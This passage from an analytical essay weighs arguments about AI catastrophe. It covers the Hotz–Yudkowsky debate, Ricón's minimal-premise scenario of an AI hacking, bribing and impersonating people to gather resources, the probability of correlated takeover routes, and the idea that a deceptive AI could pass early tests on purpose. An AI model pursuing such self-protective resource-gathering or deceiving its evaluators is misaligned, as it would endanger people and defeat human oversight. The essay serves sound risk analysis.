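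Hotz also argued that AIs would take easier resources first, such as Jupiter, and wouldn't come for people for about a thousand years. To check this, *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a LessWrong post, calculates that robots doubling their equipment every five years would take 649 years to use up the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroid belt. That figure seems to be wrong. Those bodies have about 1.3 billion times the mass that the post says people use today, so the robots would need about 30 doublings, or 150 years. On the post's own assumptions, then, Yudkowsky was right to object in the debate that exponential growth leaves less time than Hotz supposed.

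### What Hotz thinks reproduction would limit

Two months before the debate, Hotz talked at length about machines that reproduce. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he says that AI "kills everything we call society today" but not the human species, because killing everyone is incredibly hard. He imagines survivors living rather like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology.

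Hotz expects the AIs to die out because a robot needs a repair shop and a chip factory, while a bird can survive and reproduce without civilisation. He thinks people will build a superintelligence long before they build a machine as robust as a bird. When Fridman suggested that a robot might carry a 3D printer, Hotz asked how it would etch the silicon or add the impurities that make a chip work. Hotz thought a machine containing everything needed to copy itself would be enormous, and doubted that even our whole civilisation could yet reproduce itself on Mars.

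This is close to the probe test, but Hotz does not use it to argue that AI is harmless. He thinks the need to reproduce limits how long the AIs would last, but he expects them to destroy society first, with a lot of help from people who misuse them. He therefore accepts much of the industrial argument but rejects the idea that an AI must be able to outlive us to threaten us.

### Arguing from general principles

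Yudkowsky bases his case on the idea that we can predict that a cleverer opponent will win even if we can't predict how. In the debate, he said that no group of people could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, however much they practised. This is a good answer to anyone who demands to know every move in advance. But Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent. If it had only a king, a competent beginner with a king and queen could beat it. Similarly, a cleverer AI could still lose if it started with too little, and the industrial sceptic wants to know what it would need to start with.

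Yudkowsky ended the debate by comparing schemes for playing superintelligent AIs off against each other to perpetual motion machines. According to the transcript in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, he said that inventors make these machines so complicated that they can no longer see the flaw, but the machines fail for a simple reason. He thought that however clever the schemes are, humans will lose if none of the AIs wants humans to flourish.

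This argument is sensible when the general principle is well established, as conservation of energy is after well over a century of testing by physicists. Yudkowsky's principle concerns what happens when people share a planet with several superintelligences, which nobody has tested, so it supports weaker conclusions.

Hotz's own principle is that search and optimisation "are not magic". He points out that even a superintelligence could not crack the keys of AES, a standard method of encryption. The shortest AES keys have 2¹²⁸ possible values. If all the machines in Hotz's estimate tested one key per calculation, they would need more than five billion years to try every key.

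The encryption standard AES shows that some problems stay hard for any intelligence, but it gives little guidance on which ones. People designed AES to resist searches for its key, whereas nobody designed chemistry to stop an AI from building things. Evolution produced self-copying cells without any intelligence, although it took a planet and hundreds of millions of years.

### Three positions instead of two

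People debating AI risk often consider only two possibilities, that AI is safe or that it kills everyone. One LessWrong commenter objected that there is a third, in which AI causes limited problems that people can contain. For AI to kill nearly everyone, the commenter thinks it would need goals, stability in those goals, rapid self-improvement and the means to kill. A critic who shows that AI will lack any one of these four has refuted the claim that it will kill nearly everyone, but not the claim that it will cause limited problems.

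If each of the four conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%. Another commenter replied that rapid self-improvement and stable goals aren't necessary, because anything with the means to kill everyone should worry us. Removing those two conditions would raise the figure to 64%. The percentages are made up, but they show why the argument is largely about which conditions are necessary.

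The three-way division is a clear improvement, but a takeover that leaves people alive doesn't obviously fit any of its categories. By definition, people could not contain such a takeover, even if it killed very few of them. So a critic who shows that AI can't exterminate humanity has not shown that we would recover from whatever it did do.

### Arguing from the fewest premises

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, thinks believers could avoid much of this trouble by using only "the minimal set of premises required". He noticed that writers often explain an AI's victory by giving it self-replicating nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Many readers find these implausible and dismiss the whole subject.

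Ricón therefore assumes that the pessimists about technology are right. His AI can't improve itself much or build nanotechnology beyond what biology already does. Its weapons would look familiar to today's engineers, and it can manipulate people no better than the most skilled con artist. But it has fast reactions, an excellent memory and a talent for planning, which Ricón argues would be enough to make it dangerous.

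Ricón also rejects the idea that an AI will always find a way. Believers sometimes say that nobody in the tenth century could have foreseen air conditioning. He answers that people then did not know the relevant physics, and we mostly do. He thinks we can foresee an AI's main steps even if its detailed reasoning is alien to us. It would try to gather resources and protect itself, at first by hacking, bribing and impersonating people, and later by directing workers or building robots. An AI on its own in the Amazon jungle could do none of this, so the danger depends on its surroundings, which people can make safer.

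This seems broadly right, but we can know the laws of physics without knowing everything they allow. Physicists had known the basic equations for electrons in solids for about 60 years when two researchers discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, which surprised nearly everyone.

Ricón's other premises are also strong. He assumes that the AI's picture of the world is vastly more accurate than a person's wherever that helps it compete for resources, that safety research has failed, and that somebody has given the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. He chooses these premises to isolate the question of whether the AI could win. An AI with that goal wouldn't need to outlive us, so it would have little reason to hold back even if, as Heninger argues, it would die with its maintenance workers. But the argument can't show how likely anyone is to build such an AI.

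### Adding up several routes

Believers often say that they don't need any particular scenario to work because there are so many. This argument is weaker if the scenarios would fail for the same reasons.

Suppose that an AI could cause a disaster through an engineered disease, a captured government or molecular machines, and that each route has a 10% chance of working. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is

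1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%.

The truth probably lies somewhere in between, because different routes have some requirements in common. Each might need an AI that can plan for years without anyone catching it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI can do this, that no route works if it can't, and that each route has an even chance of working if it can. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is

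0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5%.

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one works | Chance after learning that one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.1% | 19% |
| Same requirement for all three | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Succeed or fail together | 10% | 0% |

The chance falls by more than half in the middle row because one failure suggests that the AI can't plan secretly, which would ruin the other routes too. If a sceptic showed only that the chemistry of molecular machines doesn't work, we would have no reason to doubt the AI's planning, and the chance would fall only to 15%.

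A long list of scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks if they all depend on the same doubtful ability. To rule out more than one scenario, a sceptic needs to identify an obstacle that affects many of them.

### Whether the real world slows everything down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, propose an obstacle of this kind in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory may develop a new method quickly, but companies must then turn it into useful products, and people and organisations must change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and jobs around them.

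Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, because a hospital or power company can't safely learn by letting an AI make thousands of serious errors. They also think an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with major decisions. They expect that an AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail these earlier tests. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can limit an AI's power however intelligent it is.

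One reply is that the AI industry may automate itself before other industries do, as Cotra expects. An AI could then become self-sufficient while most hospitals were still deciding what AI to buy. A deceptive AI might also pass the early tests on purpose, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on.

Another reply is that an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt a technology. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry reached computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but the hospitals were more vulnerable because they were slow to install it.

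Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against scenarios in which an AI has to build a new industry or persuade institutions to hand over authority. It is much weaker against an AI that attacks systems people already rely on, or that helps a human attacker. Like Ricón, they recommend making society more resilient to such attacks.

### What each side could fairly ask for

A sceptic could reasonably ask a believer to choose an outcome and describe at least one complete way of reaching it, with rough estimates of the people, equipment and time needed. If a step fails, the believer can switch to another route, but should then say what that route needs and become less confident if the same problem affects it. The sceptic could also ask what we should expect to see beforehand. Miessler hopes that early AI attacks will be loud and clumsy enough to alarm governments before a competent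 one succeeds. Someone who expects no warning should explain why, since otherwise any year without warning signs would be consistent with the theory.

A complete plan for killing everyone would be too much to ask for. Yudkowsky declined to explain in the debate how he would do it, which was sensible even if it frustrated Hotz. He agreed that killing literally everyone with a disease would be difficult. Trusted experts could examine dangerous details in private and publish only their conclusions.

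Believers could fairly ask sceptics to name, in advance, an ability that would change their minds. Cotra and Lee came close to this when they agreed to watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well they work. A sceptic should also say which outcomes an obstacle prevents. The difficulty of making chips is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could outlive humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't help start a war.

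Hotz and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement that both could state precisely, which was whether superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky thinks the AIs would find a way to cooperate. Hotz is 99% sure that this is impossible for complex systems in the real world. If he is right, people might be able to play rival AIs off against each other.

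Researchers have shown that simple programs can cooperate in this game if they can read each other's code. Hotz replies that he would never show his source code to someone he was negotiating with. Experiments could test whether AI agents can cooperate without showing each other their code, though a failure by today's agents would not prove that a superintelligence would fail too. One reader thought clever AIs were much more likely to play people off against each other's AIs than the other way round.

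How much proof to demand also depends on what the proof is meant to justify. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and the regulator doesn't have to predict how it will crash. By that standard, the companies building very powerful AI owe the public evidence of safety, even if no critic can describe the disaster in detail. But Yudkowsky wants international control of AI chips, and both men agreed in the debate that a body with that much power sounded terrifying. Anyone who proposes such a drastic remedy needs better evidence than the fact that nobody can rule out the danger.
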